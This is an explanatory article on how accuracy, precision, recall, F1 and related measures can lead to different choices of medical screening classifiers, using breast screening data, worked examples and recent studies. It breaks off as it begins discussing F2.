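# Choosing precision, recall or F1 as the criterion for selecting medical screening classifiers

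## What do accuracy, precision, recall and F1 measure in screening?

Screening means testing people who have not sought care for symptoms of a disease, to find those who should have further tests. National programmes screen for breast, bowel and cervical cancer, for eye disease in people with diabetes and for several conditions in newborn babies. Nearly everyone tested does not have the disease being screened for. In 2024/25, the English breast programme screened 2.15 million women and found 19,291 cancers, or 9 for every 1,000 women (NHS England, *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high*, 2026).

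In screening, a classifier is a rule that labels each person positive or negative. It may be a radiologist's judgement, a cut-off on a blood test or a trained model. Developers and health services often choose between classifiers by a single number, usually accuracy, precision, recall or F1. All four are calculated from the same four counts, but the best classifier by one measure may not be the best by another. The rarity of the disease strongly affects some of these measures but, in principle, does not affect recall.

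### From score to call-back

A model usually gives each person a score, and the people who run the programme set the threshold at or above which a score counts as positive. Those who test positive come back for further tests, and only those tests determine who has the disease. WHO's *Screening programmes* (2020), a guide for policy-makers in Europe, likens the first step to a sieve that separates people who probably have the condition from those who probably do not.

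In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial in which software scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists had instructions to call back women with the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false positive. Of the 39,996 women in the group with AI support, 861 came back for tests, which found cancer in 244.

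Precision and recall describe a yes-or-no decision, so their values depend on which step's decisions are counted. The software gave its top score to about a tenth of all examinations, so if the programme had called back every woman with that score, about one in ten would have gone for tests. With radiologists also judging the examinations, about one in 46 women went for tests.

One of the two kinds of error a screening test can make is a false alarm, a positive result in a person without the disease. In English breast screening, the follow-up can include a clinical examination, more mammograms, ultrasound and a needle biopsy. *Healthcare professionals' experiences of caring for women with false-positive screening test results* cites reviews in which some women still worried about breast cancer up to three years later. Some other diseases have riskier follow-up tests, such as colonoscopy,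 which can perforate the bowel. *Parental Views on the Psychosocial Impact of False-Positive Results Following Newborn Screening* studied parents whose babies had false alarms for a rare immune disease. Most felt immense relief when told their baby did not have the disease, but others were left confused or resentful. A false alarm can also put people off screening. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites an analysis of more than 3.5 million screenings in which 77% of women returned after a correct negative result, compared with 61% after a false alarm that led to an early repeat check.

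A missed case is a negative result in a person who has the disease, and it does harm by delaying diagnosis. WHO's *A short guide to cancer screening* (2022) warns that after a negative result patients and their doctors may ignore important symptoms. Cancers found between screens, called interval cancers, generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening, though not all of them are missed cases. About 3 in 1,000 women with a normal breast screening result develop an interval cancer before their next three-yearly appointment, according to the British government's *Breast screening information for women diagnosed with breast cancer between screening appointments*, and most of these cancers grew after the screen.

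Missed cases are rare but may be fatal, while false alarms are common and usually much less harmful. A single score has to either combine the two kinds of error or leave one out.

### The table of results

In a hypothetical screening of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease. The classifier flags 90 of them and 495 of the 9,900 healthy people. Each person is a true positive, a false negative, a false positive or a true negative.

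| Result | Has the disease | Does not have the disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 90 true positives (TP) | 495 false alarms, or false positives (FP) | 585 |
| Negative | 10 missed cases, or false negatives (FN) | 9,405 true negatives (TN) | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Machine learning and medicine grew up with different names for some of the same fractions.

| Measure | Name in medicine | Calculation | In the example |
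|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| Specificity | Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 9,405 / 9,900 = 95% |
| Precision | Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 90 / 585 = 15% |
| Accuracy | Accuracy | (TP + TN) / everyone | 9,495 / 10,000 = 95% |
| F1 | F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 180 / 685 = 0.26 |

Recall and precision are easy to confuse because both have the number of true positives as their numerator. Recall divides it by the number of people who have the disease, while precision divides it by the number with a positive result. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that recall and specificity are conditional on the patient's true state, which nobody knows on the day of the test. Precision is conditional on the test result. For a woman called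 back after cancer screening, precision is the chance that she has cancer. Recall is more useful for judging what share of cancers the programme finds.

A useless rule can score perfectly on any one of recall, specificity and precision. Flagging everybody gives 100% recall, and flagging nobody gives 100% specificity. In *Classification evaluation*, Lever, Krzywinski and Altman (2016) describe a hypothetical test that flags only the single most certain case, which gives it perfect precision even though it misses all the other patients with the disease.

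F1 is meant to prevent these tricks by combining precision and recall. It is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to the count formula in the table. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two parts, so the example scores 0.26, whereas the ordinary average of 15% and 90% would be about 0.53. Flagging everybody in the example gives an F1 of only 0.02. The formula leaves out true negatives, so with 90 true positives, 10 missed cases and 10 false alarms, F1 is 0.90 whether the classifier correctly clears no healthy people or 10,000 of them. It gives false alarms and missed cases equal weight, so using F1 implicitly treats them as equally important.

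In radiology, the "recall rate" is the share of screened people whom the programme asks to return for tests. This is a different measure from recall as defined above, so it is called the "call-back rate" from here on. In the MASAI trial, the call-back rate with AI support was 2.2%, while recall was 80.5%. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the recall figure as sensitivity in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

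### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold adds people to the flagged group and removes nobody, so the number of true positives rises or stays the same. The number of people with the disease does not depend on the threshold, so recall never falls.

When the threshold is lowered, precision falls if the disease is less common among the newly flagged people than among those already flagged. This is what usually happens, because a useful score ranks the likeliest cases highest, but precision can also rise. If the highest-scoring person is healthy and the next two have the disease, precision goes from 0 to one half to two thirds as the threshold drops past each of them. Such rises matter mostly at the top of the list, where the flagged group is still small.

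*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a simulated example with 2,000 people, 200 of whom have the disease. At a threshold of 0.568, recall was 78% and precision 70%. At 0.280, recall was 95% and precision 35%. The lower threshold found 34 more cases and produced 281 more false alarms, about eight for each extra case. The number of false alarms per extra case rose from about five in the first step down, from 0.568 to 0.5, to about 18 in the last, from 0.353 to 0.280.

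The choice of threshold depends on the exchange rate, which is the number of extra false alarms a programme accepts to find one more case. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. For a calibrated model, the threshold sets the exchange rate. Van Calster and colleagues explain that a threshold of 10% risk means accepting up to nine false alarms per case. Another common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random person with the disease scores higher than a random person without it. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, dividing every predicted risk by 100 would not change it, even though the model would then put every patient's risk at 1% or less.

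### Why precision is low when disease is rare

Precision follows from three quantities: recall, specificity and prevalence, the share of the tested people who have the disease. Among N people, N × prevalence have the disease, and the classifier flags a fraction of them equal to its recall. The other N × (1 − prevalence) are healthy, and it wrongly flags a fraction of them equal to 1 − specificity. Precision is the first group of flagged people divided by both groups together, and N cancels:

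precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

Now hold recall at 90% and specificity at 95%, and let the disease become rarer. The counts are for 10,000 people.

| Prevalence | Cases found | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% | 94.5% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
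| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 2% | 95.0% | 99.9% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes across the three rows, because nearly everyone is healthy in each, but the number of cases falls tenfold from one row to the next. Precision is quicker to calculate using odds. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by recall / (1 − specificity), which is 18 here. At a prevalence of 1%, the odds rise from 1:99 to 18:99, which is a probability of 15%.

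Precision in real programmes is close to what the formula predicts. In MASAI's AI-supported group, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and another 1.55 per 1,000 were diagnosed between screenings, so prevalence was about 7.7 per 1,000. With recall at 80.5% and specificity at 98.5%, the formula gives a precision of 29%, and the trial's first report gave 28.3%. Precision is similar elsewhere. *Predictors of re-attendance at biennial screening mammography following a false positive referral* reports 29% for the Netherlands in 2019. In England in 2023–24, 16,677 of the 68,664 women who went for further checks had cancer (24%), according to NHS England's *Record breast screening level* (2025).

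ADNEX, a model used outside screening, estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant in women who are already due for surgery. Van Calster and colleagues tested it on 894 such women, 49% of whom had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 10%, it flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 benign ones. Its specificity was 64%, far below MASAI's 98.5%, but its precision was 72%, more than twice MASAI's, because cancer was much more common among these women than among women being screened.

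A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without the prevalence. Developers often test models on collections of images in which disease is much more common than in the screened population, so precision falls when the models are used for screening. Baygin and colleagues give the example of a classifier with 80% recall and 90% specificity. Its precision is 89% when half the people have the disease and 0.8% when one in 1,000 does. This calculation assumes that recall and specificity stay the same, but they may not, since the cases in a screened population can be milder than those in a hospital's files. WHO's 2020 guide lists both the spread of severity and prevalence as factors that affect precision.

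A test with 15% precision is still useful if the next test is safe and good at clearing healthy people. In the example, a positive result raises a person's chance of disease from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 6.5, and a negative result lowers it to about 1 in 940. Some programmes therefore choose a low threshold and rely on a second, more specific test to rule out false positives. Raising precision to 50% while keeping recall at 90% would require a specificity of 99.1% at 1% prevalence, or 99.9% at 0.1% prevalence.

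### Accuracy without finding anyone

The last column of the table shows a rule that flags nobody. At 1% prevalence, 99% of people are healthy, so the rule is 99% accurate and has higher accuracy than a classifier that finds nine cases in ten. Its recall and F1 are zero, and its precision is undefined because precision divides by the number of people flagged. Its balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, is 50%.

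Flagging nobody gives higher accuracy than using the classifier whenever the classifier's precision is below one half, meaning that false alarms outnumber true positives. Both rules label the true negatives correctly and the missed cases incorrectly, so they differ only on the people the classifier flags. Among those people, the classifier gains one correct label for each true positive and loses one for each false alarm, compared with flagging nobody.

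All the breast programmes above fall below that line. England's programme would have had higher accuracy in 2023–24 if it had sent no one for further checks. About 35,000 more women would have had the correct label, but the programme would have missed all 16,677 cancers that it found.

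## Can the choice of metric change which classifier is selected?

Yes, it can, even among ordinary classifiers. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom have the disease, and can choose from three classifiers. Classifier A finds 400 cases with 200 false alarms, B finds 600 with 500 false alarms, and C finds 900 with 5,000 false alarms. The last row of the table shows the rule that flags nobody.

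| Classifier | Cases found | Missed cases | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 600 | 200 | 99.2% | 67% | 40% | 0.50 |
| B | 600 | 400 | 500 | 99.1% | 55% | 60% | 0.57 |
| C | 900 | 100 | 5,000 | 94.9% | 15% | 90% | 0.26 |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 99.0% | undefined | 0% | 0 |

A has the highest accuracy and precision, B has the highest F1, and C has the highest recall. A programme that selected by accuracy or precision would choose A and miss 600 of the 1,000 people with the disease. One that selected by recall would choose C and miss 100, but it would call back 5,900 people, compared with 600 for A.

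Ranking classifiers by accuracy is the same as ranking them by fewest errors. A makes 800 errors, B makes 900 and C makes 5,100. A classifier that flags nobody makes 1,000, so it ranks above C.

B finds 200 more cases than A and raises 300 more false alarms, or 1.5 per extra case. C finds 300 more cases than B and raises 4,500 more false alarms, or 15 per extra case. Accuracy falls at both steps because it weights a false alarm the same as a missed case. Recall does not count false alarms, so it rises at both steps, while F1 rises from A to B and falls from B to C. A programme willing to accept 10 false alarms per extra case should use B, and one willing to accept 20 should use C. Net benefit would lead to the same choices.

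If one classifier finds at least as many cases as another in the same group of people, with no more false alarms, it scores at least as well on all four measures. The measures can therefore disagree only when one classifier finds more cases but also gives more false alarms. Lowering a model's threshold usually increases both.

### Choosing a model and choosing its threshold

A, B and C could be the same model with three different thresholds. If so, the table does not show which model is better, and AUROC would be identical in all three rows.

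One fair way to compare models is to set their thresholds so that they have the same recall. They then find the same number of cases, so the model with the fewest false alarms has the best precision, specificity, accuracy and F1. Another way is to make each model flag the same number of people. The model that finds the most cases then has the best precision, recall, accuracy and F1. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that net benefit also gives the same ranking as precision and recall when the models flag the same number of people.

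The best model can depend on how many people the programme can call back for testing. Suppose model X finds 600 cases among the 1,000 people it scores highest, and 800 among its top 6,000. Model Y finds 500 and 900 respectively. A programme that can test 1,000 people should use X, and one that can test 6,000 should use Y. Developers using a metric that favours a short list would therefore choose a different model from those using one that favours a long list, even if they set each threshold carefully.

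Developers often skip that step and compare models at a default threshold of 0.5. Wanniarachchi Kankanamge, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Federated Vision-Language and Vision-Only Models for Privacy-Aware Breast Cancer Imaging*, show how misleading this can be. They trained five models to separate thermal images of healthy breasts from images that the data set labels "sick", and tested them on 53 images from 52 patients. One model, a version of OpenAI's image-and-text model CLIP, had an AUROC of 0.940, so it ranked the images well. Its macro F1 at the default threshold was only 0.385. (Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding the sick images and one for finding the healthy ones.)

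The model gave almost every image a score above 0.5, so it flagged all the sick images but also 93% of the healthy ones. The researchers then kept the same model but picked a new threshold using a separate set of images, and macro F1 on the test images rose to 0.867.

At the default threshold, macro F1 ranged from 0.385 to 0.943 across the five models. With a threshold chosen separately for each model on other images, it ranged from 0.849 to 0.923. Most of the apparent gap between the best and worst models therefore came from the thresholds. Three of the five models scored slightly lower with their new thresholds, which can easily happen with so few images.

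The study's reported rates are enough to calculate the four headline measures at the default threshold, although it did not set out to compare them. One model had the highest accuracy and F1. Three others tied for the highest precision because they gave no false alarms. The model with the highest recall flagged nearly everybody, and AUROC was highest for one of the three models with perfect precision.

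These results are weak evidence about which model is best, because the researchers trained each model only once and the uncertainty ranges for AUROC overlapped. The year an image was taken also predicted its label with an AUROC of 0.974, because nearly all the later images were of sick patients, so the models may have learned to recognise differences in how the images were taken. However, the effect of the threshold on F1 does not depend on what the models had learned.

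### How prevalence can reverse a ranking

F1 can also rank the same two classifiers differently in different groups of people. Suppose rule D has 90% recall and 90% specificity, and rule E has 60% recall and 99% specificity. The table shows how they compare if only the prevalence changes.

| Prevalence | F1 of D | F1 of E | Accuracy of D | Accuracy of E | Precision of D | Precision of E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
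| 50% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 90% | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 20% | 0.78 | 0.73 | 90% | 91% | 69% | 94% |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.46 | 90% | 99% | 8% | 38% |

D has the higher F1 when half the people are ill, and E has the higher F1 when 1% are. The ranking by F1 switches at a prevalence of about 15%. The ranking by accuracy switches at about 23%, so at a prevalence of 20% D has the higher F1 but E has the higher accuracy.

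D always has the higher recall. Precision is always higher for E because a positive result from E multiplies the odds of disease by 60, compared with 9 for D.

The reversal in F1 reflects a real change in how many false alarms D gives for each extra case it finds. Among 10,000 people at 50% prevalence, D finds 1,500 more cases than E and gives 450 more false alarms, or 0.3 for each extra case. At 1% prevalence, it finds 30 more cases and gives 891 more false alarms, or about 30 for each extra case. Even at 1% prevalence, a programme that would accept 50 false alarms to find one more case should still use D, despite its much lower F1.

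This matters for enriched test sets, which contain extra cases and are often used by developers to test classifiers. Enriched sets are useful because a random sample of 5,000 people at 1% prevalence contains only about 50 cases, so each case changes recall by two percentage points. A sample of 1,000 people, half of them ill, contains 500 cases and gives a much steadier estimate.

Developers who choose the classifier by accuracy or F1 would pick D on the enriched set, where half the people are ill, but E in a population with 1% prevalence. The same problem affects thresholds. If D and E were one model with two thresholds, choosing the threshold with the highest F1 on the enriched set would give the lower one, which would cause many more false alarms in use.

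Developers can avoid this by measuring recall and specificity on the enriched set, then calculating precision, accuracy and F1 at the prevalence they expect in the programme. Baygin and colleagues sort 22 measures by whether they change with prevalence when recall and specificity stay fixed. Eleven change, including accuracy, precision, F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four cells of the table of results. The other 11, including balanced accuracy, stay the same. The correction can fail if the screened cases are milder than those in the enriched set.

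Guillén-Teruel, Caracena and colleagues (2025), in *FILM*, studied the effect of case mix in real data. One of their seven data sets holds the records of 86,867 patients with COVID-19, 1,141 of whom died. They made new versions in which deaths were more common, up to 40% of patients, and trained and tested models on each. Of the eight measures they tracked, F1 was the most closely tied to the share of deaths and AUROC the least. The same was true in a mammography data set. Because they retrained the models each time, these results don't separate the effects of enriching the test set from those of enriching the training data.

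### How often do choices differ in real data?

Several recent studies have checked whether different metrics lead to different choices of classifier. None set out to compare accuracy, precision, recall and F1 with one another, and none used data from a screening programme as its main test.

Guillén-Teruel and colleagues come closest to answering this question, since their eight measures include accuracy and F1, though not precision or recall alone. They compared techniques for training a model when one class is rare, such as duplicating the rare cases or creating artificial ones. For each pair of measures, they counted how often the same technique scored highest on both. On the COVID-19 records, the top technique differed between two measures 66% of the time on average (99% confidence interval 52% to 79%), and the top technique was almost never the same for F1 and AUROC. On a data set of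 speech sounds, the average was 52%.

Some of the disagreement in those figures is due to chance rather than the choice of measure. Each comparison used only a fifth of the data for testing, so two techniques with nearly equal scores can easily swap places. The study does not report how often a single measure would pick different techniques on two random parts of the same data, which would show how much disagreement to expect by chance.

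*TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) covers far more data sets but does not compare precision, recall or F1. It tested 23 models on biomedical data in table form, such as health records and measurements of genes and proteins. On 48 data sets with a yes-or-no outcome, it ranked the models by AUROC and by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. The two rankings were very similar overall, with a median correlation of 0.926, but the top model was different on 19 of the 48 data sets.

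The two measures can be highly correlated and still often rank different models first, because the best models often had similar scores. Across the benchmark's full collection of 94 data sets, there was no statistically significant difference between any two of the ten best-ranked models. On a typical data set, the two measures shared two of their top three models. Switching measures would often change which model is selected, but the new model might not be noticeably better or worse.

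The top model changed on 12 of the 23 data sets in which one outcome was at least twice as common as the other, but on only 7 of the 25 more balanced ones. One would expect a difference in this direction if the choice of measure matters more for rare diseases. But with so few data sets, the difference could be due to chance, and data sets with few cases also give noisier rankings.

The same study found that the top model changed more often when models were selected by the quality of their predicted probabilities. Selecting by the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome) changed the top model on 26 of the 48 data sets, and selecting by a measure of only calibration error changed it on 44. A model that ranks patients well may therefore be a poor choice for a programme that needs to tell patients their risk.

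In *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026) took networks already trained on one collection of images and trained them further on a new medical imaging task. For each of eight tasks, they ranked 12 of these networks by accuracy and by AUROC. For breast ultrasound, the network first trained on images of colon tissue came joint second by accuracy and eleventh by AUROC.

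The disagreement is less dramatic than it looks because the ultrasound test set had only 156 images. The colon network classified 134 of them correctly, four fewer than the winner, and tied with three other networks. The researchers also tuned the networks separately for each measure, so the two ranks come from different training runs. On five of the eight tasks, the same starting point came first or tied for first by both measures, to three decimal places.

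Rankings changed almost as much when the metric stayed the same and only the training data changed. On the ultrasound task, the network pretrained on blood cell images ranked third by AUROC when trained on all the images, sixth when trained on one random 5% subset, and tenth when trained on another. A study that trains each model once and then compares two metrics cannot separate the effect of the metric from that of the training sample.

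Sometimes all the models also score so close to the maximum on one measure that it barely separates them. On the blood cell classification task, every network had an AUROC of at least 0.997, so the AUROC ranking rested on differences of a few thousandths. Accuracy on the 3,421 test images ranged from 90% to 97%, a difference large enough to matter to someone who needed the labels.

Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2025), in *Benchmarking ECG FMs*, compared eight models that read electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They used a data set with 71 possible labels and set each model's threshold separately for each label so that recall was 80%. Ranking the models by average specificity gave the same order as ranking them by average AUROC. Ranking them by average F1 gave a similar but not identical order.

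For any single label, specificity and F1 must rank classifiers in the same order once recall is fixed, because only the number of false alarms can differ. The disagreement therefore almost certainly comes from averaging over the 71 labels. Flagging an extra 1% of healthy people lowers specificity by the same amount for every label, but its effect on F1 depends on how common the condition is. Al-Masud and colleagues put more weight on specificity for a related reason: conditions are less common in their data set than in the general population.

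The agreement between AUROC and specificity is reassuring for someone planning to run a programme at about 80% recall. But it covers only eight models and one data set, and AUROC could still favour the wrong model at 95% recall. The result is also weak evidence about selecting by accuracy or F1 at a default threshold, because the comparison removed the differences in recall that cause much of the disagreement between metrics.

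In the example of A and B, a small test set could reverse which classifier has the higher accuracy. Suppose both use the same model with different thresholds, and a developer tests them on 5,000 people instead of 100,000. B would flag about 25 people whom A does not, typically 10 with the disease and 15 without. A has the higher accuracy only if the healthy people in that group outnumber those with the disease. By chance, B would have the higher accuracy about one time in seven. With 100,000 people, the expected numbers are 200 with the disease and 300 without, and a reversal would be very unlikely.

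The preference for C on recall is much more stable. Even with 50 cases in the test set, C would find about 45 and B about 30. Chance can therefore explain many of the changes between nearly equal models in these studies, but not the large differences that arise when measures favour very different numbers of call-backs.

### Which measures do researchers use?

Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024: ICML, which covers machine learning in general; FAccT, which covers the fairness of automated systems; and CHIL, which covers machine learning for health. They used a language model to identify the papers with yes-or-no classifiers and record which measures those papers reported.

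| Measure | ICML | FAccT | CHIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.8% | 61.3% | 33.6% |
| AUROC | not the most common | not the most common | 78.8% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 8.7% | 2.9% | 27.7% |

Precision, recall and F1 each appeared in fewer than a quarter of the relevant papers at all three conferences. Health researchers mostly reported AUROC. A paper that reports only AUROC leaves the choice of threshold to whoever deploys the model.

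The counts are approximate. A check with a second, more capable language model confirmed the main pattern, and the researchers checked a handful of papers by hand. They found the records for accuracy and AUROC reliable, but could not always tell whether a paper had used precision and recall as measures or had only mentioned them when describing a curve. The survey also counted the measures that papers reported, and a paper can report five while using just one to choose its model. Competitions make that choice explicit because the organisers have to rank entries by a single number. One mammography competition used a form of F1.

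## How does F1 weigh a missed case against a false alarm?

Choosing a model's threshold by F1 means accepting a certain number of false alarms to find one more case, and that number depends on the highest F1 the model can reach. If the best F1 is 0.2, the limit is nine false alarms per extra case, but if the best F1 is 0.9, it is only about 1.2. F1 doesn't include any measure of how harmful a biopsy or a late diagnosis is.

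### A measure made for document search

F1 comes from information retrieval, the study of how to find relevant documents in a large collection. The computer scientist C. J. van Rijsbergen described the measure behind it in the chapter *Evaluation* of a 1979 textbook. He wanted a single number that combined precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, with recall, the share of relevant documents that are returned. His measure, E, was lower for better systems, and F is 1 − E.

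According to Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, Chinchor proposed the measure in 1992 for a conference on extracting information from text. Its name seems to have been an accident, as they trace the letter F to a different function in van Rijsbergen's book. Machine learning researchers adopted the measure later, and health researchers only recently.

In a document search, the true negatives are the irrelevant documents that the system leaves out. There may be millions of them, and their exact number is often unknown and doesn't matter to the person searching. If another million irrelevant documents are added to the collection and the system leaves them all out, its score should not improve. Precision, recall and F1 would all stay the same.

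Van Rijsbergen also assumed that a searcher who would give up one unit of precision for one unit of recall would not make the same trade again. The harmonic mean fits this assumption, but Christen and colleagues point out that other averages, such as the geometric mean, do too. The assumption is reasonable for someone who already has several useful documents and has less need of another. It is harder to defend in screening, because each case is a different person and finding the hundredth cancer matters as much as finding the first.

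### When does flagging one more person raise F1?

In terms of the table of results,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The equal weights on false alarms and missed cases are misleading, because finding a case does more than remove a missed case from the denominator. It also adds a true positive, which counts in the numerator. The combined effect is easier to see after splitting the denominator into TP + FP, the number of people flagged, and TP + FN, the number with the disease:

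F1 = 2TP / (people flagged + people with the disease)

Suppose the programme flags one more person, who has probability p of having the disease. The number of people with the disease does not change, so the denominator rises by 1 whether this person is ill or healthy. The numerator rises by 2 if the person is ill and by 0 if not, which is 2p on average. If D is the old denominator, the expected new F1 is (2TP + 2p) / (D + 1). This is higher than the old F1, 2TP / D, if

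(2TP + 2p) × D > 2TP × (D + 1)

Subtracting 2TP × D from both sides leaves 2p × D > 2TP, or p > TP / D. Since TP / D is half of F1, flagging one more person raises the expected F1 only if that person's probability of disease is more than half the current F1. (The calculation treats the total number of cases as known, which makes almost no difference when a programme screens many people.)

In the example of 10,000 people with 90 true positives, 495 false alarms and 10 missed cases, F1 is 0.263. Flagging one more person with the disease would raise it by about 0.0025, and flagging one more healthy person would lower it by about 0.0004. The gain is 6.6 times the loss, so flagging someone raises F1 on average if their risk is above 13%.

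A developer with a calibrated model can therefore flag people in order of risk, highest first, and stop when the next person's risk is below half the F1 reached so far. Adding that person would move TP / D towards their risk but not past it, so adding anyone further down the list, whose risk is no higher, would lower F1 as well.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that the threshold that maximizes a calibrated model's F1 is half of that maximum F1. Since F1 cannot be more than 1, this threshold is never above 0.5. The common default of 0.5 maximizes a calibrated model's accuracy, but it is generally too high for F1 unless the model is perfect.

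If the model is not calibrated, the rule still holds for the true share of people with the disease at each score, but not for the scores themselves. In the simulated example from Baygin and colleagues, only about one in six of the people newly flagged at a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.568 had the disease, although the model had given them all scores of at least 0.5. F1 was 0.74 at the higher threshold, so more than 37% of them would have needed to have the disease for F1 to rise. With a model like this, the developer has to search for the best threshold on separate data. (Probabilistic F1, the form used in the mammography competition, works from the scores and needs no threshold.)

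### From threshold to exchange rate

A threshold of 10% allows nine false alarms per case because, of 100 people at that risk, about 10 have the disease and 90 do not. In general, flagging people whose risk is exactly t gives (1 − t) / t false alarms per case. Substituting F1/2 for t gives an exchange rate of 2/F1 − 1 false alarms per case.

| Best F1 | Best threshold | False alarms accepted to find one more case |
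|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 19 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 9 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 4 |
| 0.57 | 28.5% | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 45% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 |

The last column applies to people whose risk is at the threshold. Most of the people flagged have a higher risk, so the average number of false alarms per case is lower.

The same exchange rate determines which of two classifiers tested on the same people has the higher F1. Classifier A in the earlier example has an F1 of 0.5, so a classifier that finds more cases has a higher F1 if it adds fewer than three false alarms per extra case. B adds 1.5, so its F1 is higher, at 0.57. At that F1, the limit is 2.5 false alarms per extra case. C adds 15 for each case beyond B's total, so its F1 is lower than B's.

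Two very different classifiers can also have the same F1. Christen and colleagues give an example with 1,000 people, 300 of them in the class of interest. One classifier has 94% precision and 65% recall, and another has 65% precision and 93% recall. Both have an F1 of 0.769. The second finds 85 more cases and gives 136 more false alarms, or 1.6 per extra case, which is the exchange rate at that F1. If these were screening results, the first classifier would miss 105 people with the disease and the second would miss 20, but selecting by F1 would not favor either.

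In real programmes, F1 can allow fairly few false alarms for each extra case found. The AI-supported group in the MASAI trial had a precision of 28.3% and a recall of 80.5%, so its F1 was about 0.42. Calling back one more woman would have raised F1 only if her chance of cancer was above 21%.

Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-Measure*, propose a related measure, F-star, which is TP / (TP + FP + FN). It is the share of people with the disease or a positive test who are labelled correctly. F-star always ranks classifiers in the same order as F1, and the exchange rate is 1 / F-star. For B, F-star is 600 / 1,500, or 0.4, which again gives 2.5 false alarms per case.

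### Why a better model gets a stricter threshold

The exchange rate between missed cases and false alarms depends on the F1 score itself, so improving the model changes how many false alarms the programme accepts. Suppose two calibrated models each divide 100,000 people into three risk groups, and 1,000 of these people have the disease. The table leaves out each model's large low-risk group, where fewer than one person in 300 has the disease.

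| Model | Risk in the group | People | Cases | F1 if the programme flags this group and any above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 20% | 2,000 | 400 | 0.27 |
| Weaker | 10% | 3,000 | 300 | 0.23 |
| Stronger | 75% | 800 | 600 | 0.67 |
| Stronger | 20% | 1,000 | 200 | 0.57 |

To maximise F1, the programme would call back people with a 20% risk if it used the weaker model, but would not call them back if it used the stronger one. Yet a person with a 20% risk is equally likely to benefit from further tests in both cases, and the tests are equally unpleasant.

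With the weaker model, the programme finds 400 cases and accepts 1,600 false alarms, or four for every case. If it called back both of the stronger model's higher-risk groups, it would find 800 cases with 1,000 false alarms. Finding the last 200 of those cases would again mean accepting four false alarms for each, but would lower F1. Choosing the threshold by F1 would therefore use the improvement mostly to reduce false alarms, and leave those 200 people undiagnosed.

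Lipton and colleagues contrast this with the usual rule when the harm of each kind of error is known, in which the threshold depends only on those harms. Under F1, the decision about one person also depends on everyone else in the group. In their example, an item with a probability of 0.1 counts as positive if it has the highest probability in its group. But if the group is large and every other item has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3, so an item needs a probability above 1/3 to count as positive.

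If recall and specificity at each score threshold stay the same, the best F1 is lower when the disease is rarer. A programme that maximises F1 therefore accepts more false alarms per case for a rarer disease, whether it is mild or deadly.

### When the scores contain no information

Suppose a model gives everyone a risk of 1% in a population where 1% have the disease. It is calibrated but useless, because it cannot tell one person from another. Flagging nobody gives an F1 of 0. If the programme flags people at random, the expected F1 rises with the number flagged, reaching a maximum of 0.0198 when everyone is flagged. Half of that maximum is 0.99%, just below the 1% risk the model gives everyone.

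Lipton and colleagues proved that, at any prevalence, the best policy under F1 with an uninformative model is to flag everyone. In a population of 10,000 with 100 cases, this would send all 9,900 healthy people for further tests. Selecting by accuracy would instead lead to flagging nobody.

The exchange rate can vary only within limits. Any programme could flag everyone, so a model's best F1 is never lower than the F1 from doing so. The number of false alarms accepted per extra case therefore lies between 1, for a perfect model, and 1 divided by the prevalence, for a useless one. At 1% prevalence, the range is 1 to 100.

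The problem can be hard to notice when developers average F1 over many labels. Lipton and colleagues studied how to assign 26,853 subject headings to biomedical articles, and found that if a model loses the information it needs to recognise a rare heading, it assigns that heading very often at the threshold that maximises average F1. A system that screens one image for many diseases could have the same fault. If it could not detect one rare disease at all, it would flag nearly everyone for that disease at the best threshold for average F1, and the average would barely show the fault.

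### Does F2 fix the problem?

F-beta is a version of F1 with an adjustable weight, β. Van Rijsbergen intended it for a user "who attaches β times as much importance to recall as precision". F1 is the case where β is 1, and F2, where β is 2, puts more weight on recall. In counts,

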